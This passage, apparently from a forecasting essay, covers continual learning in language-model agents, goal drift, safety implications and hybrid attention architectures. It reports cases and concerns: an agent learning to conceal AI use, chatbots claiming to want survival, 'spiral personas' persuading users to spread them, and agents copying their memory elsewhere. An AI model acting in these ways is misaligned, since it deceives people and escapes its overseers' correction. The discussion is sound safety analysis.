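Herd compares a language model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge but can't form new memories. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But even data entry has recurring errors and odd cases. An ordinary worker soon learns to spot them, perhaps after a hint that two fields are easy to mix up. The amnesiac's employer would have to write every such detail into the instructions, which would be maddening. Agent developers do much the same when they refine prompts and write training examples by hand, and Herd has heard that this is just as maddening.

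An agent with a memory would need less of this work and could take on more kinds of jobs. The argument is strong for jobs that repeatedly involve the same employer's habits, files and exceptions, but weaker for short, self-contained tasks, which language models already do well without a memory.

In June 2026, Herd and members of Aether, a small AI safety research organisation, began publishing *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of six posts. The series adds an argument based on AI research. Human researchers get better over years by learning from their failures and from other people's advice. Language model agents collectively gain research experience much faster than any one person, but they haven't become as good at whole projects as capable people do after years of practice. AI companies want to automate their own research, so they would gain a great deal from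 a method that turned this experience into skill.

In the series, an agent is an effective continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly, learns useful things efficiently and keeps its existing abilities. Researchers call a severe loss of existing abilities "catastrophic forgetting". Some current agents are already weak continual learners.

### How a system could store what it learns

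| Mechanism | What lasts after a session | Use by mid-2026 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Text files that the scaffold adds to the model's input | Common in coding agents | Deciding what is worth writing down |
| Retrieval | A larger store, from which software selects relevant entries | OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and probably ChatGPT | Finding the right entry |
| Fine-tuning | New weights from a separate training run | Common, with data that developers choose | Cost, delay and catastrophic forgetting |
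| Weight updates during use | Weights that change as the system gains experience | Rare | Choosing what to learn from without damaging other abilities |

Notes are the simplest mechanism. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md, where a user or the agent can add instructions and lessons. *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, the fifth post in the series, quotes several people who think little more will be needed. Daniel Paleka's method is to give the model a long input, put all useful feedback in the notes file, and move any section that grows too long into a separate "skill" file. Dean Ball wrote in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his earlier projects when it began a new one. It would find, for instance, that a dataset had needed a non-obvious processing step two months before, and plan for it. Ball considered this the kind of insight a software engineer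 gains on the job.

Retrieval works with a much larger store. In a typical system, software converts each entry into a vector, compares it with a vector for the current situation and puts the closest matches into the model's input. Herd likens this to human episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The entries are usually text, but a method called Cartridges compresses documents into sets of vectors that the network can use directly. A supervisor can't read these vectors as text, although each set still corresponds to known documents.

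Fine-tuning resembles the way people absorb facts and skills until they no longer recall where they learned them. It normally requires a separate training run, so the agent can't use a new lesson right away. In February 2026, the research company Sakana AI published a way to shorten this delay. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of additional weights for the language model, approximating the effect of fine-tuning.

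Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has gone further towards learning during use. It has trained its Composer model on users' coding sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. But Cursor retrains the model on data from many users, which is different from an agent changing its own weights while it works for one person. Such an agent would be expensive to offer because, as a commenter on Herd's 2025 essay pointed out, a company with separate weights for each user could no longer send a request to any idle machine.

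Frequent new releases also favour storing lessons as text. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, notes that companies replace their models every few months. The new model would have to be trained on any lessons stored in the old model's weights, or the user would have to stay one model behind. Notes can be moved to the new model without retraining. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that researchers now largely treat continual learning as managing the context, the material a model receives as input.

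*Continual Learning Bench* shows that storage alone doesn't produce good learning. The benchmark covers six fields, including software engineering, disease outbreak forecasting and strategic games. Tasks within each field share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's strategy, so only a system that remembers earlier tasks can improve. A "gain" measure separates what the system learned during the test from what it could already do. The agents tested ranged from models that kept everything in context to models with dedicated memory systems, and all had room for improvement. Agents often read too much into what they had just observed. A bigger memory store wouldn't correct this, because the agents misjudged what to learn. This fits Herd's view that memory and metacognition have to improve together.

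### Whether text is enough

Byrnes denies that notes can support the deepest kind of learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

His reason is that the concepts build on one another. Nobody can follow an explanation of eigenvectors without understanding matrices and matrix multiplication. Weeks of study change the connections in a student's brain, so a page that was gibberish at first eventually makes sense. The model's weights don't change, so for each new token it must work out the whole chain of concepts within a fixed number of layers. In Byrnes's view, the model's own notes don't remove this limit, because it has to process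 them in the same way as the pages of the textbook.

A commenter replied that the notes do more than this, because each written token carries a result from the network's last layers back to its first. The model could write an explanation of matrices that its early layers can process quickly, then build on it. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write such explanations, and to try another when one doesn't help. Byrnes answered that no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra. The commenter still thought such a text might exist for a plausible near-future model, but conceded that current models would fail the test. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

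The commenter's other reply, which matters more for forecasting, is that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because statistics, machine learning and computer science already have well-developed concepts, which models learn in training. Text could then be enough for most jobs, and for much of AI research, even if Byrnes is right about new fields of science. The Aether series says there is a strong case that some parts of effective continual learning need weight updates, because language models are bad at handling large amounts of interrelated new material in context. The series does not confidently predict which mechanism will prevail. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* argues for combining learning in weights with learning in context, much as people do. The human hippocampus stores an event quickly, and the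 brain later replays important events so that the slower-learning cortex can absorb them.

Experts also disagree widely about timing. Aether and Herd published survey responses from nine people, mostly AI safety researchers, though not everyone answered every question. Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual learning agents within three years below 50 per cent. Four of six thought the first transformative AI would more likely than not be a continual learner. On each forecasting question the answers ranged over 70 percentage points. The survey was small and, by the organisers' own account, low-effort, so the spread of answers is more informative than the majorities.

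Prominent forecasters outside the survey are just as divided. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expected that fixing agents' shortcomings, including their lack of continual learning, would take about a decade. Two months later Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would probably "get solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that his prediction and a similarly optimistic remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, led some people online to wonder whether the company's researchers knew something others didn't. Douglas's prediction is hard to score because the verdict could depend on whether notes files count as continual learning or weight updates are required.

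### How new beliefs could change goals

An agent's stored conclusions can change how it applies its values. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. The child may not care about animals any more than before, because the new fact alone changes what that concern requires. Most of what an agent learns will be harmless, such as which folder a report belongs in, but Herd sees no neat way to separate lessons that make an agent more useful from lessons that change its goals.

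*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the Aether series, describes several ways this could happen. One is that work becomes a kind of training. A company can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever its job rewards. The post compares this to people paid by the billable hour, who may become less honest about how they spend their time. It also cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which an agent learned from a simulated student who wanted homework solved without obvious signs of AI use. An agent trained on such feedback gets better at concealment, although this alone doesn't show that its wider goals have changed.

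Reflection could also change goals. An agent that should be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and it may resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. It can apply that ranking in later sessions only if it has memory that lasts between them. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, calls it "value systematization" when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His example is a person who begins with ordinary moral intuitions and ends up a utilitarian. Developers may encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the model's intended character, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

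Finally, agents that share a memory could pass values on to one another. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that values involving long-term influence would spread especially well, because an agent with such values has a reason to pass them on. He thinks most such values are dangerous.

There is little evidence that memory has changed a model's values. Herd's 2025 essay cites chat sessions, apparently mostly in ChatGPT, in which the model calls itself "Nova", claims to be self-aware and says it wants to survive. He also mentions long conversations between language models that reportedly ended in radical statements, including a plan for a revolution. The third Aether post describes "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to post text online that other people could use to recreate the characters.

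None of these was a controlled experiment, and Herd himself calls the evidence anecdotal. The models may have been playing roles that their users encouraged. The conversations between models took place within one context, so they didn't require lasting memory. The Aether series still listed realistic studies of goal shifts as a project for others to take up. A convincing experiment would give two copies of an agent the same work, let only one keep its notes, and then present both with the same moral conflicts. If the copies behaved differently, the researchers could delete the notes and check whether the difference disappeared.

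In the survey, eight of nine respondents expected continual learners based on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected early transformative ones to drift significantly as a result. An agent might reflect and confirm the values it started with. Careful training of a model's character could make this more likely, and the series recommends more research on it. Herd also argues that present alignment work would still be useful for agents with memory, because they would still have a language model at their core and the values that developers give that model would still matter.

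### What lasting memory does to safety methods

An agent that keeps learning undermines many alignment techniques as well as pre-release tests. Stephanie Chan points out in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) that these techniques also assume a single static model. The third Aether post describes the problem as losing the "last-mover advantage" that developers have now because safety training and testing come after a model has acquired its abilities.

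Retesting is difficult. Evaluators can fill an agent's memory with invented entries, but a real memory contains months of connected events, in which one decision led to the next. The post expresses doubt that anyone could build an equivalent before release. Filtering training data also becomes less effective, because the agent may later read and remember information about weapons or safety monitoring that developers left out. A malicious user could teach the agent such material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

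How serious these problems are depends on the mechanism. The third Aether post distinguishes updates that people can read from updates they can't, and bounded updates from those that could take the agent arbitrarily far from the version the company tested. The post calls it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unreadable, unbounded updates to the public, and more plausible that they will keep such agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. But developers of open models might release these riskier agents, and if the agents were much more capable, competition could push companies to do the same.

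Readable memory would let supervisors inspect and delete an agent's lessons, and correct a mistake without waiting for the next model. An honest agent that remembered its past actions could also explain them better. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the fourth post, is therefore partly about how to steer developers towards safer designs. One idea in the series is that agents should make their safety-critical updates in text even if they store other lessons in weights. Readable memory also carries a risk, because an agent could copy everything it had learned to another computer as a few files.

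### A learner more like the brain

Byrnes thinks Herd is adding parts to the wrong kind of system. He expects that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, whatever scaffolds and training developers add. He cites the brain as evidence that a better learning algorithm exists. The human cortex has a fairly uniform structure, and in Byrnes's view it learns almost everything from scratch. People invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design, though none of these has a straightforward connection to the tasks the brain evolved for. The brain's learning algorithm must also be simple enough to fit in the genome.

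In *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, Aether and Herd report that Byrnes thinks it much more than 50 per cent likely that someone will build AI on similar algorithms. Such a system would not need a separate memory added, because it would learn the same way during training and use. Byrnes guesses that it could reach human level on roughly one consumer graphics card, with a thousandth of the training computation that language models used in 2022. A small group might therefore develop it with little warning. By contrast, most developers who extend language models would need the large computing facilities that current models run on.

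Byrnes answers the usual objection, that somebody would already have found such a powerful algorithm if it were within reach, by comparing the search to that for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof may turn out to be elegant and still be hard to find. But the comparison also weakens any prediction of when the algorithm will arrive. The brain is proof that the algorithm is possible, but researchers may not discover it before extended language models become dangerous. Byrnes acknowledges that decades of work and billions of dollars have not been enough so far.

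One reader of Byrnes's argument still saw a reason to take the possibility of AGI within ten years seriously. The reader estimated that a training run with roughly the computation of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, so many more people could afford to experiment. The reader thought this and similar considerations shouldn't by themselves raise the probability of AGI within ten years above about 25 per cent. Another reader noted that several alternatives to the transformer had matched it without substantially surpassing it, which suggests that scale matters more than the particular network. Byrnes would presumably reply that these alternatives still learn mainly by imitating human text.

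### Scaling without new components

Others think that the gaps Herd identifies will close without any new component. They can point out that reading, mathematics and reasoning all improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5 without a separate module for each. One contributor to *Perspectives on Continual Learning* argues that present systems learn worse than people on the job because they are worse at judging whether they have done something well and learn less from each experience. The contributor sees both as differences of degree, which reinforcement learning is already reducing. The AI writer Samuel Hammond argues that attention already does some of what learning would do. The vectors that a model stores as it reads make it behave as if its weights had changed, so a long enough context might remove most of the need to change them.

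These arguments are fairly strong for metacognition and executive function, which developers may be able to train into a network without redesigning it, but weaker for memory. A network's context is normally cleared when a session ends, however large the network is, so something has to carry the lessons over. Mowshowitz and Paleka rely on notes and skill files. They think these files avoid the need for a breakthrough, which may be right, but in a forecast of the whole architecture the files are still a memory component in the scaffold. Their view therefore contradicts the prediction that agents will learn by changing their weights, but is compatible with Herd's broader prediction that agents will have a lasting memory.

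A forecaster could begin to test these views by giving successive models the same long project, once with notes and once without. If the models without notes caught up with those that had them, scaling alone would be closing the gap. If only the models with notes improved, Herd's case for a memory component would be stronger. Testing Byrnes's view would take a harder project that requires concepts absent from the training data. He would expect language models to fail it with or without notes, and a success would count heavily against his view.

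## Judging which designs will work and be adopted

A list of missing components usually contains several candidates for the same function, and most candidates never reach a widely used model. Between 2018 and mid-2023, researchers proposed dozens of substitutes for full attention that need less computation, and none displaced it outside a few niches. Since then, several developers of open models have replaced most of their attention layers with fixed-state layers, as in Solar Open 2. To judge a candidate, forecasters can ask what the design cannot compute in theory, whether its advantage lasts as models grow, how much it costs to run, and whether developers who publish their designs are using it.

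### What a network cannot compute

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text at the same time, which makes training fast on chips that do many calculations in parallel. But its number of layers is fixed, so one pass through the network has the same number of consecutive steps however long the text is. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) derives a formal limit from this. The proof uses circuits of simple gates, each of which outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. If a transformer's internal numbers have realistic precision, such a circuit can reproduce anything the transformer computes in one pass, without getting deeper as the text gets longer. Complexity theorists call the problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, and they called this the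 parallelism tradeoff.

The limit matters for state tracking, which means following a series of changes to find the final state. Suppose five balls lie in a row and a text lists swaps. If the balls in positions 1 and 3 swap, and then those in positions 3 and 5, the first ball ends up in position 5. In the opposite order, it ends up in position 3. Theorists widely believe, but have not proved, that no circuit of fixed depth can solve this problem for arbitrarily long lists. *M²RNN* (2026) explains that tracking chess moves and evaluating programs are at least as hard.

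Layers with a running state seem well suited to such problems. In a state-space model, a family that includes the S4 and Mamba designs, each layer updates its state by the rule

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

where x_i is the vector for the current token, h is the state, and the matrix A_i determines what happens to the old state. In S4 this matrix is the same at every step. In Mamba it is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the state by a separate factor and never moves anything from one position to another. Multiplying diagonal matrices gives the same result in any order, so the product can't record which swap came first. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, proved that both designs stay within TC⁰, like the transformer.

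They also trained small models to combine long sequences of permutations. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries its state forward, needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers to reach 90 per cent accuracy as the sequences grew longer. A state-space model slightly altered so that the whole matrix A depends on the current token also needed only one layer.

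A similar alteration appears in Gated DeltaNet, a fixed-state layer that several recent hybrid models use. In an extended version, each step multiplies the old state by a decay factor and by the matrix I − 2βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is between 0 and 1. If k points along the difference between two positions and β is close to 1, multiplying by this matrix nearly swaps their contents. The original version uses β instead of 2β, so it can weaken or erase the old contents in the direction of k but can't reverse them.

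*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a task in which a model follows changing pointers and then looks up the bit that one of them indicates. A hybrid with the extended layers was essentially perfect at every difficulty. Without the factor of 2, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent on a hard version, not much better than guessing. Yet the factor made almost no difference to ordinary language modelling. At about a billion parameters, the hybrid scored 0.669 with the factor and 0.667 without it on a measure of how poorly a model predicts correct answers in mathematics, code and general questions. The paper acknowledges that this result may conflict with its theory.

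Forecasters who use this test typically go wrong by treating a limit on one component as a limit on the whole system. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and it does not cover models that read their own output. A model with a chain of thought can write down where the balls are after each swap. A forecaster who concluded in 2022 that systems built on transformers would never track long series of changes would have overlooked this component, which developers added two years later.

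Theory is more useful for predicting where a design will need extra computation or data. A transformer can compensate for a theoretical limitation with more layers, more written steps or more training data. *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking* (2026) cites experiments by Shakerinava and colleagues in which transformers needed substantially more data as sequences grew longer, and reused little of what they had learned at other lengths. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that combining DeltaNet and attention layers can reduce how much a model has to write down. Developers will adopt such a hybrid only if that reduction matters for the work they want the model to do.

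### Whether an advantage lasts as models grow

In a scaling experiment, researchers train rival designs at several sizes, fit a curve to each design's results and compare the curves. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting text), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. The coefficients A and B measure how much the design suffers from having few parameters or little data, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly more of each helps. If one design has a lower coefficient and its rival a higher exponent, the first can be better in small models and worse in large ones.

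*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs in more than 100 models, ranging from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, and found that the designs' ranking changed with size. The Evolved Transformer, produced by an automated search, beat the ordinary transformer on a language understanding test at the two smallest sizes, scoring 66.2 to 65.3 at the second. At the next size it lost, 70.5 to 74.0. Performer, an early design that uses linear attention to reduce compute, barely improved with size. Its error measure fell by 2.7 per cent between two of the larger sizes, compared with 8.4 per cent for the transformer. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best design at every size.

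A new design's advantage can also grow with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of prediction accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Testing only the smaller models would have led someone to seriously underestimate the transformer. The paper extrapolates to a gap of 352 times for an early transformer recipe at 2023 levels of computation, but that figure is very uncertain because none of its models had more than 29 million parameters.

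Merrill and colleagues ran the most useful recent comparison for hybrids, training each design at seven sizes on the same data. The table gives some of their scores on the prediction-error measure described above, so lower is better. Both hybrids have three fixed-state layers for every attention layer.

| Design | 60 million parameters | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
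| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Gated DeltaNet only | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |

The Mamba-2 hybrid was ahead of the transformer at the first six sizes and behind at the seventh. The reversal may be real, or it may reflect a lucky run for the transformer, which improved unusually sharply at the last step. Models of the same nominal size also differed somewhat in actual parameter count. A forecaster who had stopped at 760 million parameters would have seen no sign of the change in either case.

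When the researchers fitted the formula with the same exponents, 0.22, for all designs, B was 83.7 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If everything else in the formula is equal, the transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.77, times as much data to reach the same loss. Because the exponent is small, a 12 per cent difference in B makes a large difference in data. The small exponent also magnifies uncertainty in B, so pairing the opposite ends of the two confidence intervals gives ratios from 1.09 to 2.98.

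They then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters, Olmo Hybrid, to compare with Olmo 3, an existing transformer of about the same size. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a factor of 1.54. This is good evidence that the advantage holds at that size, but the curves can't show whether it holds in much larger models. The curves predicted the loss of a transformer with 32 billion parameters to within 1.7 per cent, but that margin is larger than the difference between the two 7-billion-parameter models, which is about 1.4 per cent.

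Pretraining loss is also a weak guide to how a design will respond to later training. After further training with a recipe developed for Olmo 3, the hybrid did better than the transformer on general knowledge but scored 10.2 on a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with the transformer's 20.4. Merrill and colleagues expect training data adapted to the hybrid would help, and they found its scores depended heavily on software settings. Still, the agents that safety planners worry about will get much of their ability from later training, so forecasters should also look for comparisons of rival designs made after it.

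Forecasters typically go wrong here by extending a scaling curve beyond the model sizes or the kind of training it covers. They can also easily misjudge a whole class of designs by looking at one member. Performer's results were a good reason in 2022 to doubt Performer, but Gated DeltaNet scales much better, and it belongs to the same broad class of designs whose compute grows linearly with sequence length.

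### What a design costs to run

While a transformer generates text, it keeps two vectors for each earlier token in every layer and attention head, a key and a value. The key is for computing relevance scores and the value holds the information that the layer averages. Software stores them so that the network doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. In many models, groups of heads share their keys and values. A large model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes for each number. It stores

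80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

where one factor of 2 is for the key and the value and the other is for the bytes. For a million tokens that comes to about 328 gigabytes, for one user, in addition to the model's weights. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many data centres use, has 80 gigabytes of memory.

If three out of every four layers keep a fixed-size state instead, only 20 layers store keys and values, and the total falls to about 82 gigabytes plus the fixed states. Each state in Olmo Hybrid takes about 1.1 megabytes, so sixty would add 0.07 gigabytes, and even much larger states would hardly change the total. A 1.1-megabyte state takes less memory than one layer's keys and values once the text is longer than 270 tokens.

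| Design of the 80 layers | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Full attention in all 80 | 328 GB |
| The same, with 1-byte numbers | 164 GB |
| Full attention in 20, attention to the last 4,096 tokens in 60 | 83 GB |
| Full attention in 20, fixed states in 60 | 82 GB |
| Sparse attention in all 80, with every token still available | 328 GB |

A server with 1,000 gigabytes free for stored keys and values could serve three such users with full attention and twelve with the hybrid. The network also has to read the stored keys and values to produce each new token, so a smaller store saves time too. The incentive to shrink the store is strongest for agents that work through long files and for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates a great many long answers. It is much weaker for short conversations, because at 4,000 tokens the full-attention model stores only 1.3 gigabytes.

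The calculation shows that developers have a strong reason to stop using full attention in every layer, but it doesn't show what they will use instead. Limiting most layers to the last 4,096 tokens, a technique called sliding-window attention, saves almost exactly as much memory as fixed states. Olmo 3 already worked that way. Sparse attention selects a few earlier tokens for each new one, which saves computation, but it saves no memory if every earlier token must stay available for later selection.

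A more efficient model may still perform worse, because a fixed-size state has to compress everything the model has read and can lose details that full attention would find. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, Falcon Mamba, which has no attention layers, scored 68.2 at 4,000 tokens and 4.7 at 32,000. Hybrid models avoid most of this loss because they keep some attention layers, which can still look up exact details. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. That 14-point gap shrinks to about 6 when both models use the same method of adapting to long texts, so part of it may come from the method and not from the layers alone.

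Actual savings also depend on software. With 4,000-token outputs, Merrill and colleagues measured 3,077 tokens per second for the hybrid on one machine and 2,164 for Olmo 3. But the hybrid gave poor answers unless they switched off an optimisation, probably because small rounding errors accumulated in its running state. Switching it off reduced the hybrid's speed to 1,565 tokens per second. The hybrid still used fewer chip-hours for reinforcement learning, because it needed fewer chips to hold the same number of answers. For 32,000-token outputs, they projected about 59,000 chip-hours for the slowed-down hybrid and 74,000 for Olmo 3. The comparison somewhat overstates the hybrid's advantage, because Olmo 3's heads do not share keys and values, as the heads of many newer models do.

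Forecasters who rely on efficiency tend to assume that a more efficient design will be adopted, or to compare a new design with an outdated version of the old one. Full attention was obviously inefficient on long texts well before 2020, but it remained the standard for years, partly because engineers kept finding faster ways to run it.

### The hardware lottery

A better design can lose because it fits the available machines badly. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the hardware lottery in a 2020 essay of that name. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Deep neural networks are one of her examples. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s but made little use of it at scale until graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at the necessary calculations.

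A popular design then becomes harder to displace. Chip makers improve their products for it and programmers write fast code for it, so a rival starts at a disadvantage unrelated to its merits. The recurrent network that tracked permutations with one layer shows how this can happen. It applies a non-linear function to its state at every step, which gives it the ability that transformers lack, but each step can't start until the previous one finishes, so a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once is mostly idle. State-space layers leave out this non-linear function so that the chip can process a long text in parallel.

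Hooker's argument doesn't explain every case in which one design loses to another. Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations rather than hours, so a chip that ran the LSTM slowly would not have affected their comparison, and the transformer still won easily. They concede that researchers have spent years learning how to configure large transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs. This difference in effort could make a good design look worse than it is, even on a chip that favored neither design.

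A forecaster should therefore find out why a candidate is slow. Missing software is a temporary problem. Later software improvements, for example, recovered much of the speed that Olmo Hybrid lost. Steps that must run one after another are a more lasting problem, although new chips or a cleverer formulation might reduce it. *M²RNN* is a recent attempt to make non-linear recurrent networks practical for language modelling. If such a network matched the best hybrids in both training time and accuracy, the parallelism tradeoff would constrain forecasts much less.

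### What developers release

Developers who publish their models' weights usually publish the design too, so outsiders can count how many of these models use each component. Some recent hybrids are listed here.

| Model | Year | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H | 2025 | 8% | Mamba-2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 15% | Mamba-2 |
| Kimi Linear | 2025 | 25% | Kimi DeltaNet |
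| Olmo Hybrid | 2026 | 25% | Gated DeltaNet |
| Solar Open 2 | 2026 | 25% | Fixed-state layers |

The Chinese company Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next in 2025 and again in Qwen 3.5 in 2026. A second use is stronger evidence than a first, because by then the company knows what the design is like to train and run. However, five or six hybrids don't represent that many independent judgements, because developers read one another's reports. A ratio of three to one may be popular partly because an earlier model had it.

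Adoption can also show why developers want a component. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear all leave out the factor of 2 that makes accurate state tracking possible. Their developers probably chose these layers mainly for efficiency or better general performance. Someone who had forecast hybrids because transformers can't track state would have been right about the component, but largely for the wrong reason, and might expect abilities that these models don't have.

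Some developers have tried designs that need less computation, then returned to full attention. MiniMax, another Chinese company, released MiniMax-01 in January 2025 with seven linear attention layers for each full attention layer. In October it released M2, which uses full attention in every layer. MiniMax said its hybrid had done as well as full attention on the usual tests, but weaknesses in multi-step reasoning became clear at larger scale. It also found the software for linear attention less mature. Olmo Hybrid's weak mathematics results after further training are consistent with this account but don't confirm it, because the two models differ in their layers and training. DeepSeek chose a design between full and linear attention for V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, in which a small scoring component selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to.

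Adoption can be misleading evidence that a design works. MiniMax dropped its hybrid design in M2, only nine months after MiniMax-01, so a count made in the summer of 2025 would have included it among the companies moving to hybrids. Companies also don't usually publish designs that failed, and a small experimental model may attract as much attention as a company's main product. Most importantly, open models show what is feasible and affordable, but the first system that needs a given safety method may come from a company that keeps its design secret. It would make sense to weight each release by how much computation went into it and how many people use it, and to check whether the developer's next large model keeps the component.

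### How often components change

Before evaluating a particular design, a forecaster can check how often developers replace that kind of component, which depends on how central it is. Since 2017, most developers have replaced the transformer's original methods for representing word order, keeping internal numbers in a stable range, and transforming each vector within a layer. Many have also swapped ordinary layers for expert layers. But nearly all leading models whose design is public still use attention in at least some layers.

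Laplace's rule of succession turns such a record into a rough probability. If something has happened s times in n years, the rule gives it a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) in the next year. Attention has been completely replaced zero times in nine years, so the chance is 1/11, or 9 per cent, for the coming year and 17 per cent over two years. If the move to hybrids counts as one replacement, the figures are 18 and 32 per cent. The rule treats every year alike, so a forecaster who thinks the amount of computation needed for long texts is becoming a more pressing problem should give a higher probability.

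Frequent changes have mostly had small effects. Gundlach and colleagues found that individual changes to the transformer's components since 2017 each reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than two. These gains also overlap, so multiplying the separate improvements predicted that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM in small models, when the measured figure was 7.9. Rare, larger changes matter most. The researchers estimate that the step from LSTM to transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. A new component is therefore quite likely to appear within a few years but unlikely to change much.

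Much more evidence comes from ablations, experiments in which researchers remove or alter one component and measure how performance changes. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collects 935 ablations from 161 publications. In the 568 that removed a component entirely, performance got worse in 68 per cent, stayed about the same in 19 per cent and improved in 13 per cent. Spiro compares these results with mutations in living organisms, where 1 to 6 per cent are beneficial in the species he considers. He attributes the higher figure in AI to engineers' ability to search deliberately.

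The proportions are poor base rates for how often adding an untried component helps, let alone how often developers adopt one. Researchers usually run ablations on a finished design, often to show that their new component helps, and removing part of a design that its makers have already tuned will usually hurt performance.

The data are also inconsistent. Spiro collected 140 of the experiments by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795 from papers. None of the 140 showed an improvement, compared with 15.3 per cent of the 795. Spiro says this is because he collected only removals, whereas the model also found substitutions that improved performance. But if all 140 were removals, the language model extracted the other 428 removals, and these must include all of the roughly 74 that improved performance, or 17 per cent. The two methods therefore give different results even for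 removals, possibly because of extraction errors.

Some of the effects Spiro reports may have the wrong sign. He calculates each effect as the new score minus the old one, divided by the old one, which works for measures like accuracy, where higher is better. But if removing a component raises an error rate from 5 to 6 per cent, the formula gives +20 per cent, which looks like an improvement. He describes no correction for measures where lower is better. Checking a random sample of the 74 improvements against the original papers would show how much this matters.

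Spiro also fits an S-shaped growth curve to 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024 and estimates that the total will level off at about 142. That would mean only 17 more, fewer than the 19 he counts in 2021 alone. The estimate depends on which designs he lists as separate architectures, and a close fit to past data is weak evidence about where such a curve will flatten, so the estimate isn't a good reason to lower the probability of a new design.

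A study could answer the forecaster's question better by listing components when researchers first propose them, then counting how many appear in leading models three or five years later. The substitutes for attention proposed before 2023 would be a good starting point, because there were dozens and only a few ideas from that period, such as linear attention and sparse selection, have reached large released models.

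## A worked forecast: reasoning in text or in hidden vectors

A suitable question for a complete forecast is whether the strongest AI systems will keep reasoning in text or switch to hidden vectors. It concerns a single component, chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the answer, and *AI 2027* has already predicted a date for the switch.

### Two kinds of recurrence

A transformer can pass a result from its last layers back to its first only by writing a token. The two main ways around this limit differ greatly in how much reasoning they can hide.

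The more radical way is recurrence across positions. The network feeds its final vector from one position into its first layer as the input for the next, where an ordinary model would put a token. A 100-layer network could take 1,000 of these hidden steps and so run a calculation through 100,000 layers in a row without writing any text.

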